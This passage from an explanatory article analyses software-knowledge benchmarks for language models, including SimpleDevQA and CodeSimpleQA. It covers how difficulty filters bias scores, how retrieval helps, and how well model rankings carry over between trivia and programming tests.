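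A closed-book test with short answers can't cover all of those either. SimpleQA's main requirements are that a question has one correct answer, that evidence supports it, and that it doesn't change over time. Zhang and colleagues checked 1,000 of the knowledge conversations against these requirements, and only 17.1% passed. Some failed because ChatGPT's answer was wrong, and many others because several answers would have been acceptable. For example, there are at least three good ways to handle database transactions in Spring, a popular framework for Java programs.

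### From 3,000 conversations to 5,529 questions

Since so few conversations were usable as they stood, the team used 3,000 of them to generate new questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote search queries for each conversation, and a Google search returned ten web pages. GPT-4o then used the conversation and the pages to write three questions with answers, which made 9,000 pairs in English, Chinese and Russian.

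A language model discarded questions that were ambiguous, too simple or impossible to verify. A second system, with web search, looked for wrong answers, which people then corrected. After this, 6,020 question-answer pairs remained.

GPT-4o, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and GLM-4-Plus then attempted every question. The 2,789 questions that all four answered correctly were classed as "easy" and the other 3,231 as "difficult". Finally, human annotators looked for web pages that supported each answer and removed any question-answer pair that either of two annotators rejected. This left 5,529 pairs in the benchmark.

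The questions can be quite different from what the user wanted. One user asked how to write readable, modular code that follows the SOLID principles, a set of rules for designing programs. GPT-4o turned this into a question about what the first of these principles states. Another user wanted a configuration file for Nix, a package manager, that would install the version-control program Git with its `ignorecase` setting turned off. The resulting question was which command sets `core.ignorecase` to false, and the answer is `git config --global core.ignorecase false`. A model that has learned how Git settings work in general can answer this easily, because the question supplies the setting's name and value.

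More than half of the questions (53.7%) are about APIs and frameworks, the ready-made components that programmers build on, and another 21% are about the syntax of programming languages. There are 78 questions about system design, five about compilers and three about computer networks. Zhang and colleagues see this imbalance as a sign of realism, because the questions are based on real conversations. The short-answer format probably contributes too, because it suits questions about the name of a function better than requests for advice on designing a system.

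The counts also suggest that the annotators didn't check all the easy pairs. All 491 pairs they removed came from the difficult pool, which shrank from 3,231 to 2,740. If even 1% of the easy pairs had been faulty, a check should have removed about 28. Wrong reference answers would be rare among the easy pairs, since all four models would have had to make the same mistake, but some ambiguous or trivial questions could easily have got through.

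The most likely explanation is that people checked only the difficult pairs. Those 2,740 pairs were the whole benchmark in the 2025 version of the paper. *From Conversation to Evaluation* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the version published at the ACL conference, added the easy pairs and describes all 5,529 pairs as manually verified.

The annotators rejected 15% of the difficult pairs, all of which had passed the automatic checks. A difficulty filter tends to concentrate faulty questions, because a wrong reference answer causes correct model answers to be marked wrong, which makes the question look difficult. If 5% of the 6,020 pairs had wrong reference answers and all of these ended up in the difficult pool, they would make up 9.3% of that pool. A benchmark that filters for difficulty therefore needs more human checking than one that doesn't.

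### Why GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4o

Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models on the difficult pairs, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The table shows nine of the models, with F-scores out of 100. The last column gives the combined length of the question and response in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Model | F-score | Incorrect | Not attempted | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 71.9 | 27.8% | 0.4% | 230 |
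| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0 | 26.2% | 5.9% | 918 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 68.2 | 30.7% | 1.6% | 117 |
| GPT-4o | 62.2 | 37.3% | 0.8% | 255 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 57.8 | 41.2% | 1.5% | 117 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 57.6 | 32.4% | 14.0% | 322 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.2 | 43.2% | 0.7% | 528 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.1 | 45.1% | 1.1% | 305 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 39.3 | 59.4% | 1.7% | 404 |

As on SimpleQA, models with similar F-scores can differ greatly in how often they are wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B have almost the same F-score, but Haiku answered 32% of the questions incorrectly and the Qwen model 41%.

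The judge is less reliable on SimpleDevQA than on SimpleQA. It disagreed with human graders on 9% of answers, compared with less than 1% on SimpleQA. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.83, which is usually considered high. Even so, gaps of a point or two between models on SimpleDevQA are too small to take seriously.

The strangest result in the table is GPT-3.5-Turbo's six-point lead over GPT-4o, a newer and generally much stronger model. With 2,740 questions, the margin of error is about two points either way, so chance probably doesn't explain the lead. But GPT-4o was one of the four filter models, so it had the same kind of disadvantage here as on SimpleQA Verified.

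To see why, suppose that Alder and Birch each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. Alder is one of the filter models, and the filter removes 50 questions that all of them got right. Alder must have been right on all 50, so it keeps 30 correct answers out of the remaining 50 and scores 60%. If Birch was right on 95% of the removed questions, it loses only 47.5 correct answers on average and scores 65%. The two models are equally good, but Birch appears to be five points better. In general, if a model answers a share *a* of all questions correctly, the filter removes a share *e* of them, and the model is right on a share *r* of those, then

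score after filtering = (*a* − *e* × *r*) / (1 − *e*)

For a filter model, *r* is 1, its maximum. A stricter filter increases the bias. If it removed 70 of the 100 questions, Alder would score 33% and Birch 45%.

This could account for the whole gap on SimpleDevQA. GPT-4o answered 61.9% of the difficult questions correctly and, during filtering, all 2,789 easy ones, so its score on the full 5,529 should be about 81%. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 67.7% of the difficult questions correctly, and would need to get more than 94% of the easy ones right to overtake GPT-4o on the full set. Zhang and colleagues published no scores for the easy questions, so we don't know whether it reached that level. The reported scores are therefore not evidence that GPT-3.5-Turbo knows more about software than GPT-4o.

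GPT-4o also wrote the questions, which could have helped it, because a model may tend to write questions it can answer. If so, the filter disadvantaged GPT-4o more than it appears from the scores.

Response length may also have mattered. A response is incorrect if any part of it contradicts the reference answer, so a longer response has more chances to fail. GPT-3.5-Turbo used less than half as many tokens per question as GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was just as brief, and it matched the F-score of the 32-billion-parameter version, which used more than twice as many tokens. The two leading models used more tokens than GPT-3.5-Turbo, but they are reasoning models, and the count may include their reasoning. Nobody has tested this explanation, but asking every model for a one-line answer would be an easy way to do so.

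Zhang and colleagues also asked six open models to state their confidence in each answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Answers given with higher confidence were more often correct, but accuracy stayed well below the stated confidence, as Wei and colleagues found on SimpleQA. This pattern seems to carry over from trivia to software questions.

However, a difficulty filter can make even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model is 80% confident in each of 100 answers, and 80 of them are right. If a filter removes 50 questions that the model answered correctly, its accuracy on the remaining 50 is 60%, but its confidence is still 80%. SimpleQA's trainers also chose questions that GPT-4 models got wrong. Both benchmarks therefore probably exaggerate how overconfident models are on the questions that people ask at work.

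### CodeSimpleQA

*CodeSimpleQA* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does not seem to filter its questions by difficulty. It has 1,498 questions, 782 in English and 716 in Chinese. Eight part-time annotators collected factual statements from sources including Stack Overflow (a question-and-answer site for programmers), documentation on GitHub, the official Python site and Chinese developer communities such as CSDN. They rewrote the statements as questions, and senior software engineers reviewed the results. The published samples cover topics such as Oracle's database functions and `onRestart()`, a method that Android calls when a user returns to a stopped screen.

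The paper is unclear about how many questions went through this process. According to the paper, annotators started with about 1,500 statements, produced 680 question pairs and kept 312 after at least three reviewers had approved each one. But the question counts per topic add up to 1,498, so this review may cover only about a fifth of the benchmark. The rest may come from the other sources listed in one of the paper's tables, including "self-constructed" questions, and it is hard to tell how carefully anyone checked those.

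GPT-5 had the highest F-score in both languages, 62.9 in English and 67.2 in Chinese. OpenAI's o3 scored 61.2 in English and 62.1 in Chinese. No other model scored above 54 in English. Among models with downloadable weights, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the best English score, 46.6, while the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, scored 11.0. As with trivia, larger models generally did better.

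Most models scored higher in Chinese. Yang and colleagues suggest that differences in training data are responsible, but the annotators collected Chinese and English material from different sites, so the Chinese questions may be easier. Translating each set into the other language would show which explanation is right.

Some of the paper's claims about individual topics don't match its tables. For example, Yang and colleagues list software engineering among the topics on which models do well, but in English every model scored lower on it than on the benchmark as a whole, often by ten points or more. GPT-4o scored 36.9 on this topic and 46.7 overall, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 37.1 and 50.3. Even GPT-5 was about five points below its overall score. A software engineer who relied on the overall score would therefore overestimate how well these models answer questions on this topic.

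The paper also names theory of computation as a topic that challenges the top models, although GPT-5, o3 and several others scored 100 on it in English. Neither result is reliable, because the topic has only 11 questions across both languages. The English scores are all 0, 50, 66.7 or 100, the only F-scores possible with two questions. Bioinformatics has 12 questions, and algorithms and data structures, a core computer science subject, has 17. Results are more reliable for larger topics, such as web technologies (277 questions) and programming languages (252).

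### Training a model or giving it documents

Yang and colleagues also tried to improve a model's knowledge of software. They had DeepSeek-V3.1 write 66.9 million question-and-answer pairs from programming pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and used the pairs to train Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Its F-score rose from 33.9 to 39.2 in English and from 40.0 to 42.3 in Chinese. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model answered each question eight times and a judge model rewarded the answers that matched the reference. This raised the scores to 42.3 in English and 45.2 in Chinese.

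The total gain of 8.4 points in English is modest for so much training, and the model still scored lower than gpt-oss-120b, which had no such training. Some of the gain may come from shorter answers rather than new knowledge. The training questions included an instruction to answer in no more than 64 words, and a shorter answer usually contains fewer claims that could contradict the reference answer.

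Retrieval, which finds relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question, worked much better. Yang and colleagues compared it with their trained model on 100 questions about material from before 2024 and 100 about newer material.

| Method | Older material | Newer material |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 71 | 68 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 42 | 24 |

The paper concludes that retrieval is best for documentation that changes often and that training works better for stable concepts. But retrieval was 29 points ahead on the older material too. With 100 questions in each group, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so this lead is much too large to be chance. The paper doesn't name the model that used retrieval. A stronger model could explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it, because GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, scored only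 62.9 from memory on the full English set.

In the experiment, the trained model did much worse on newer material than on older, while retrieval did about equally well on both. This is the closest either suite comes to testing for outdated answers, such as a recommendation of `DataFrame.append`.

Zhang and colleagues tested retrieval on SimpleDevQA by giving six models the results of a Google search. The F-scores are again out of 100.

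| Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 68 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 52 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 51 | 66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45 | 68 |

The average gain was 13.2 points. (The text of the conference version gives 11.3, but the scores in its chart average 13.2.) The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 23 points to 12, mainly because the small models gained most. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, ranked second from memory, but with search it tied for last with an 8-billion-parameter model. Someone choosing a model for an assistant that reads documentation would have learned little from the scores in the first column, except that GPT-3.5-Turbo was ahead.

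The differences that remain after search probably depend more on how well each model uses the pages it receives, or on how much it writes in reply, than on missing facts. If missing facts alone separated these models, search should have narrowed the gaps between them without producing such reversals.

Search also left many more errors than it did on SimpleQA Verified, where it nearly eliminated them. The best of these six models scored only 72. This doesn't prove that software questions are harder to look up, because these models were older and weaker and received documents from a fairly simple retrieval system. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge not testing agents that can search repeatedly and decide what to read next. Current coding assistants work more like that and would probably do considerably better.

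### The same models on both suites

The table compares eight models that took both tests. The SimpleDevQA scores combine all three languages and cover only the difficult pairs.

| Model | SimpleDevQA | CodeSimpleQA, English | CodeSimpleQA, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 71.9 | 47.5 | 53.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0 | 46.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 64.0 | 34.7 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o | 62.2 | 46.7 | 50.7 |
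| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 58.6 | 31.3 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 57.8 | 33.9 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.2 | 40.7 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 54.7 | 32.3 | 36.7 |

Every model scored 15 to 30 points lower on CodeSimpleQA in English than on SimpleDevQA, although both consist of short questions about software. This is surprising because SimpleDevQA's scores come from questions selected for difficulty, though a question qualified if even one of four models from 2024 answered it wrong. Apparently CodeSimpleQA's questions are harder even without such filtering, or its grading is stricter.

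If the level of a model's score doesn't carry over from one software test to another, there is no reason to expect it to carry over from trivia to software. GPT-4o scored 38.4 on SimpleQA, 46.7 on CodeSimpleQA in English and 62.2 on SimpleDevQA. These scores don't show that it knows more about software than about trivia, because the benchmarks differ in their sources, filter models and grading rules. By the formula above, a model that answers 80% of a set of questions correctly can score anywhere from zero to 80% on the questions left after filtering, depending on how many of the questions it got right are filtered out.

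Estimating how often a model gives programmers wrong answers would require testing it on a random sample of the questions they ask, including the large majority that have no single short answer.

The comparison is also a partial check on the bias against GPT-4o. On CodeSimpleQA in English, where as far as the paper shows GPT-4o had no part in choosing the questions, it was less than one point behind o3-mini. On SimpleDevQA it was almost ten points behind. A biased filter would produce this difference. But DeepSeek-V3 also did relatively badly on SimpleDevQA and was not one of the filter models, so something else must have contributed in its case, possibly its long responses.

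**Coding models.** Zhang and colleagues conclude that models specialised in programming usually know more about software than general models from the same family, but results across the two benchmarks are more mixed. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 32-billion-parameter coding model beat its general counterpart by 3.1 points on SimpleDevQA and by 1.6 and 3.3 points on the English and Chinese parts of CodeSimpleQA. These leads are small, but on the English part the coding version was ahead at all six sizes tested, from half a billion to 32 billion parameters.

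In the newer Qwen3 family, the 30-billion-parameter coding model scored lower than the general one by 5.4 points on SimpleDevQA and by 3.4 and 3.8 points on CodeSimpleQA. One possible reason, which the evidence can't confirm or rule out, is that the general Qwen3 models had already learned most of what they could from programming text, while the coding version's additional training concentrated on carrying out tasks.

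The two suites agree on both pairs, so the reversal between generations is unlikely to be specific to one benchmark. It is also consistent with the prediction by sceptics of transfer that training choices raise or lower particular models' performance in software, though two pairs are limited evidence. The word "coder" in a model's name is a poor guide to whether it will answer software questions correctly.

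Coding ability isn't a perfect guide either. A model can write a correct sorting function without knowing which class in Spring runs a database query. Models that did well on HumanEval, the test of writing short programs, also tended to do well on SimpleDevQA, but Qwen2.5-7B solved nearly 80% of HumanEval's tasks and scored only 45 on SimpleDevQA.

CodeSimpleQA also gives some evidence on whether reasoning helps more with software than with trivia. Its English results are mixed, although Yang and colleagues report that reasoning consistently improves scores. Extended reasoning lowered Claude Sonnet 4's English score from 50.3 to 49.6. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B scored 3.8 points lower than the ordinary version, while that of Qwen3-235B scored 1.3 points higher. In Chinese, all three models gained between 1.9 and 4.4 points.

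These gains are no larger than those Gekhman and colleagues found on trivia, so there is no sign yet that reasoning helps models more on short software questions than on trivia. The Qwen versions also differ in their training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The answers to CodeSimpleQA's questions may mostly be names that a model either remembers or doesn't.

### Old models and newer tests

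Most of the models in these studies are now old. SimpleDevQA's 21 models date mainly from 2023 to 2025, and the newest is DeepSeek-V3.2, from late 2025. The strongest model tested on CodeSimpleQA, GPT-5, came out in August 2025. There appear to be no published results on either suite for models released in 2026. Scores on SimpleQA Verified have risen fast, so current models would probably do considerably better on software questions too. The older findings about filters, response length and retrieval should hold up longer than the scores, though the finding about response length in particular needs a proper test.

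The more recent *Code-QA-Bench* (2026) covers ten specific software projects, with 528 tasks that a model can answer by reading the code and 100 that depend on the documentation. It tests models under three conditions to try to separate understanding of the code from memory of the documentation. Neither SimpleDevQA nor CodeSimpleQA can do this. A model that correctly says what a library function does may have memorised the manual or guessed from the function's name, and guessing will fail when the name is misleading.

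## Whether the ranking of models carries over

Scores don't transfer even between two software tests, so the main practical use of a general benchmark is to choose between models. A programmer who sees that GPT-4o is well ahead of o4-mini on SimpleQA might pick GPT-4o. That choice makes sense only if the two models rank in the same order on software questions.

Haas and colleagues ran thirteen models on SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified without search, using one judge model and each model's standard settings. Seven of these models also have English scores on CodeSimpleQA, the test that relies mostly on programming documentation, so their scores on general and programming questions can be compared. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led on general questions, is not among the seven because Yang and colleagues did not test any Gemini models.

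Including the scores that AI companies publish would add more models to the table below, but test settings differ between companies. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that o4-mini got 23.4% of SimpleQA questions right and 75.0% wrong, which gives an F-score of 23.6. Google's researchers measured 20.5 for the same model on the same questions, and a three-point difference is enough to change its place in the table.

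| Model | SimpleQA (rank) | CodeSimpleQA, English (rank) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.5 (1) | 62.9 (1) | 12.4 |
| o3 | 50.0 (2) | 61.2 (2) | 11.2 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 (3) | 46.7 (6) | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 31.9 (4) | 44.5 (7) | 12.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5 (5) | 53.5 (3) | 30.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.1 (6) | 50.3 (5) | 27.2 |
| o4-mini | 20.5 (7) | 51.1 (4) | 30.6 |

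Seven models make 21 pairs. Fourteen are in the same order on both tests and seven are reversed, so Kendall's tau is (14 − 7) / 21, or 0.33. If the two tests were unrelated, tau would be at least this high about one time in five.

Six of the seven reversals involve GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1. Both score 8 to 18 points higher than GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini on SimpleQA, but lower than all three on CodeSimpleQA. The seventh is between Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, whose scores are too close on both tests for the order to be meaningful.

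The other six reversals probably aren't due to chance in which software questions were chosen. The Chinese part of CodeSimpleQA has its own questions, and it puts all seven models in the same order as the English part. Also, the margin of error for a difference between two models on 782 questions is roughly five points, and four of the six reversals have larger gaps than that on the English part, as sceptics of transfer predicted.

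A mismatch between versions could still affect GPT-4o's rank. Yang and colleagues tested the November 2024 version, and Haas and colleagues don't give a date for theirs. CodeSimpleQA also gives a score of 50.5 for the version then used in ChatGPT. Using that score would put GPT-4o just ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 and raise tau to 0.43.

### Small models do better on software

The last column of the table shows that four models scored 8 to 13 points higher on the software test than on SimpleQA, and three scored 27 to 31 points higher. Two of those three, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, are small reasoning models.

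OpenAI's two open models are also small reasoning models. Their F-scores on SimpleQA, calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers that OpenAI reports, are 17.2 for gpt-oss-120b and 6.8 for gpt-oss-20b. On CodeSimpleQA they scored 46.6 and 35.8, about 29 points higher in each case. DeepSeek-R1, which has almost six times as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b, scored 14.7 points higher than it on SimpleQA but 2.1 points lower on CodeSimpleQA.

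So small reasoning models rank higher on software questions than on general ones. OpenAI attributes its open models' low SimpleQA scores to their size, but size seems to matter less for their knowledge of software. Their developers may have concentrated on code and documentation in training, or the facts in CodeSimpleQA may be more common in training text than facts such as a minor artist's birthplace.

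Reasoning is a less likely cause. DeepSeek-R1 and o3 are reasoning models too, and they gained only 12.6 and 11.2 points. Testing small models that don't reason would help separate the two explanations. Testing small models from other developers would also help, because all four here come from OpenAI and the pattern could result from how OpenAI trains its small models.

Part of the difference in gains comes from the narrower range of scores on CodeSimpleQA. The nine models' scores span 44 points on SimpleQA and only 27 on CodeSimpleQA, so the weakest models were bound to gain more than the strongest. But a narrower range doesn't by itself change the ranking, and neither GPT-4o nor DeepSeek-R1 kept its place.

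SimpleQA's bias against GPT-4 models doesn't explain GPT-4o's fall on software questions either. Without that bias, GPT-4o would have been further ahead of the small models on the general test, so its fall would have been larger.

### How declined questions affect the comparison

Claude Sonnet 4 declined 66% of the questions on SimpleQA Verified and GPT-5-mini declined 60%, so their low scores there reflect caution as well as ignorance. They must have been more willing to answer questions about software. If *c* is the share of all questions a model gets right and *a* is the share it attempts, the F-score can be written as

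F = 2*c* / (1 + *a*)

Claude Sonnet 4's F-score on the software questions was 50.3. If it had attempted only 34% of them, its maximum score would have been 50.6, so almost every attempt would have had to be correct. GPT-5-mini would have needed to get 93% of its attempts right. Neither success rate is plausible, so part of these two models' rise comes from answering more often rather than from greater knowledge.

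The match between the two rankings depends on how the general test scores questions that a model declines to answer. Haas and colleagues report three measures for SimpleQA Verified, and each gives a different tau with the English CodeSimpleQA scores.

| Measure on SimpleQA Verified | Tau, all seven models | Tau without GPT-5 and o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of all questions | 0.24 | −0.40 |
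| F-score | 0.43 | −0.20 |
| Correct answers out of attempted questions | 0.71 | 0.40 |

The last measure, which excludes declined questions, predicts the software ranking best. But it also makes cautious models look more reliable than they are, because they presumably attempt the questions they find easier. And with seven models and three measures, one measure could easily predict the ranking well by chance. It would be worth testing on other models before anyone relies on it.

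Of the seven models, o4-mini ranks last on SimpleQA in accuracy on attempted questions but fourth on software. Caution can't explain the difference, because o4-mini attempted 96.5% of the SimpleQA questions. The two gpt-oss models also rank higher on software, and they declined only 5% and 2% of the SimpleQA questions, so their rise must have some other cause too.

### Close competitors

Leaving out GPT-5 and o3 lowers tau on every measure. Adding the two gpt-oss models raises it, as the table shows for the original SimpleQA.

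| Models compared | Pairs in the same order | Pairs reversed | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five, without GPT-5 and o3 | 3 | 7 | −0.40 |
| Seven | 14 | 7 | 0.33 |
| Nine, with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | 28 | 8 | 0.56 |

The same seven reversals appear in all three rows. GPT-5 and o3 outscore every other model on both tests, and gpt-oss-20b scores below all the others, so including them adds many pairs that any reasonable test would rank correctly. Statisticians call this problem range restriction. A correlation found across a wide range of cases shrinks when only a narrow part of that range remains.

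With nine models, a tau of 0.56 is good evidence that the two tests are related, since unrelated tests would reach it only about one time in 45. But few people need a benchmark to tell that GPT-5 answers factual questions more accurately than gpt-oss-20b. A company that has ruled out GPT-5 and o3 because of their price is choosing among the other five of the original seven models. GPT-4o has the highest SimpleQA score of those five, but it came fourth among them on software, almost seven points behind GPT-5-mini.

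The tau of −0.40 means only that SimpleQA gave no useful guidance about these five models. It doesn't mean that a worse SimpleQA score predicts better software answers, because with five models, unrelated tests would produce a tau that low or lower about one time in four.

*Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) also found that rankings are easier to predict when the gaps in accuracy are large, although it ranked kinds of text for one model rather than models for one subject. The researchers tried to predict which kinds of text, such as reviews of different types of product, would cause a classifier to make the most mistakes. Their predicted rankings became more accurate when they artificially widened the gap in accuracy between the best and worst kinds.

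The ranking of newer models of similar strength also changes between fields. On *HalluHard* (2026), GPT-5.2 with reasoning had the lowest hallucination rate in law among models without web search, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest in coding.

### Two tests of the same subject can disagree too

The difference between trivia and software may not explain all of this disagreement, because SimpleQA and CodeSimpleQA also differ in who wrote the questions, how answers were graded and how questions were chosen. To see how much these other differences matter, we need to know how well two tests of the same subject agree.

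*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) provides such a comparison for general knowledge. A language model writes new questions from Wikipedia articles, and automatic checks confirm that the article supports each answer. Three small models try the questions, and their results guide the system towards questions that separate strong models from weak ones. The score is the share of responses that are not wrong, so declining to answer counts as a success. The models declined only 2.3% of questions on average.

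The researchers compared the resulting ranking with scores on three older tests.

| Older test | Tau with the new test |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.695 |
| TriviaQA | 0.653 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.289 |
| All three combined | 0.567 |

TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, while the other two mostly test whether it can recall facts. Its correlation is low and could be due to chance (p = 0.079). How well a model avoids repeating popular myths is evidently a poor guide to how many obscure facts it can recall, even though both kinds of test are grouped under hallucination.

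Combining the three tests also predicted the new ranking less well than SimpleQA did alone. Deniz and colleagues found a much worse case among safety tests, where an average of nine had a tau of −0.016 with their new test. The seven that measure whether models refuse harmful requests had a tau of 0.670, but the other two, which measure whether a model's output contains harmful language, pulled the average in the opposite direction. A buyer relying on a combined "hallucination" or "reliability" score therefore needs to know which tests are in it.

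SimpleQA's tau of 0.695 with the general-knowledge test from Deniz and colleagues is close to the best that could be expected, because the test's own rankings vary from run to run. The stability score they report for three separate runs implies an average tau of about 0.74 between runs. Across a wide range of models, then, rankings on one set of general questions carry over well to another.

Even when the subject matter stays the same, the ranking mostly fails to carry over among models of similar strength. The published table lists 24 models, and their combined scores on the older tests have a rank correlation (tau) of 0.68 with their scores on the new one. The researchers' own figure is 0.567, but it covers 190 pairs, which is the number that 20 models make. Among the 14 models in the middle of the older ranking, whose combined scores fall between 64 and 76, tau is only 0.20.

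Software tests show a similar pattern. Eight models have scores on both SimpleDevQA and CodeSimpleQA in English, and the two tests put 21 of the 28 possible pairs of models in the same order, which gives a tau of 0.50. The tau between SimpleQA and CodeSimpleQA, for nine models, is slightly higher at 0.56. The comparison is rough because the two sets of models are different and SimpleDevQA's difficulty filter was biased against GPT-4o. Still, it would be unreasonable to expect a trivia test to predict a software test much better than another software test does.

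Rankings agree far more when the same team creates both sets of questions and grades them the same way. The nine models' rankings on the English and Chinese parts of CodeSimpleQA have a tau of 0.89. This suggests that the testing method affects the ranking about as much as the subject does, at least among models with similar scores.

A low correlation between a trivia test and a software test is therefore weak evidence that software knowledge is separate from general knowledge. The large gains of all four small OpenAI models are better evidence, because random differences between tests would not favour one type of model so consistently. But a difference in method could also produce this pattern. For example, if these models give shorter answers than the others and CodeSimpleQA's grading is stricter about extra claims, they would gain even if their software knowledge were no better.

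### CoEval's four domains

*CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) compared model rankings across fields using the same method. A language model generated 25 questions on each of four kinds of task from a one-line description of each field. Six models answered all 100, and three judge models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored the answers. The table gives each model's rank.

| Model | Clinical reasoning | Code explanation | Legal analysis | Maths word problems | All four combined |
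|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 6 |

Three models each came first in at least one domain. The average tau between domains was 0.19, and the lowest was −0.41, between code explanation and maths. (The ranks in the table give 0.22 and −0.33, probably because the published figures allow for ties.) Apartsin and Aperstein conclude that most users would choose the wrong model if they relied on a general leaderboard.

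Most of the disagreement between the rankings comes from maths. Based on the ranks in the table, tau averages 0.47 among medicine, code and law, but about zero between maths and those three. Maths word problems require calculation and hardly any factual knowledge, so the maths result has little bearing on whether trivia scores predict software scores.

Users also seem to lose little by choosing a model from the combined ranking. Gemini Flash leads that ranking and, although it is first only in law, it is no lower than third in any domain. The paper gives only ranks for this experiment, not scores, so it isn't clear how much worse Gemini Flash does than the top model in each domain.

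Some of the ranks are also unstable. When Apartsin and Aperstein repeatedly resampled the questions, GPT-4o-mini came first in code explanation only 60% of the time. In the table, GPT-4o-mini is first in clinical reasoning and GPT-3.5-Turbo is last, but in another experiment in the same paper, with 40 clinical questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo beat GPT-4o-mini by 0.873 to 0.864. If a new set of clinical questions can change the order this much, some of the disagreement between domains must be noise.

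CoEval also tests more than recall. One sample legal question asks whether a jogger who trips over an exposed tree root in a city park can hold the city liable. The judges gave credit for reasoning, completeness and clarity as well as accuracy, so a model could rank higher without being more accurate. No human checked the questions, and at least one sample, from a related set on drug interactions, makes little sense because it describes a pregnant woman taking oral contraceptives.

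### A study that could settle the question

A better study would compare more models, chosen so that a buyer might hesitate between them. About 30 would be enough if they came out within a year of each other and their general scores were within about 15 points. If the tests were unrelated, tau would fall between about −0.25 and 0.25 in 19 cases out of 20 with 30 models, compared with about −0.6 to 0.6 with seven. The sample should include small and large models from several developers, with and without reasoning, to show why small models move up the ranking on software questions.

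The study would also need two general tests and two software tests, written by separate teams, so that researchers could compare the agreement between fields with the agreement within each field. Suppose the two general tests had a tau of 0.7 with each other, and so did the two software tests. If the tau between the general and software tests were also near 0.7, rankings would carry over as well as these tests could measure, whereas a tau of 0.3 would mean that rankings depend heavily on the subject.

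Each test should have around 2,000 questions, which reduces the margin of error for the difference between two models to about three points. The questions should be a random sample of the short-answer questions that people in the field ask. Researchers who want to remove easy questions should identify them using models they don't plan to rank.

Every model should receive the same instructions and the same limit on answer length, and the same judge should grade all the answers. Researchers should run each test twice, once with models free to decline and once with an instruction to guess, to distinguish questions a model can't answer from those it declines out of caution. They should also record the exact version of every model. In the tables of Deniz and colleagues, the model labelled "GPT-5" is GPT-5-mini, so matching its score with another benchmark's score for GPT-5 would compare two different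 models.

This comes to 480,000 short answers, which is a lot to grade, but an AI company or a large research group could easily do it. A third run in which the models can use search or documentation would make the results more useful to programmers whose assistants look things up.

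## Guessing and abstaining across professional fields

Two models can answer the same share of questions correctly and still differ in reliability, because one may guess more often instead of abstaining. In November 2025, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 each answered 39% of the questions on a test of professional knowledge correctly. On the remaining questions, Grok 4 gave a wrong answer 64% of the time and GPT-5 81%. At those rates, 1,000 questions would produce about 390 correct answers from each model, but also about 390 wrong answers from Grok 4 and 494 from GPT-5.

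The test was AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It uses the same instructions, judge model and method of writing questions in all six of the professional fields it covers. Differences in method therefore matter much less when comparing its fields than when comparing SimpleQA with CodeSimpleQA, where they made the reversals hard to interpret.

### How GPT-5 wrote the questions

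In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. They chose these fields because people who work in them increasingly use language models and need precise facts. Together the fields account for 44% of US wages. The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), lists Python data libraries among 89 sub-topics, so the benchmark may well include questions about pandas.

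GPT-5 wrote, revised and filtered the questions, starting from authoritative sources such as a product's official documentation. Many drafts needed revision because they made sense only to someone with the source open. For example, GPT-5 changed a question about what error JavaScript throws "in the example of super.prop" to ask which type of error JavaScript throws when a program uses the `delete` operator on `super.prop` (a `ReferenceError`). It also dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last changed, which has nothing to do with how Python works.

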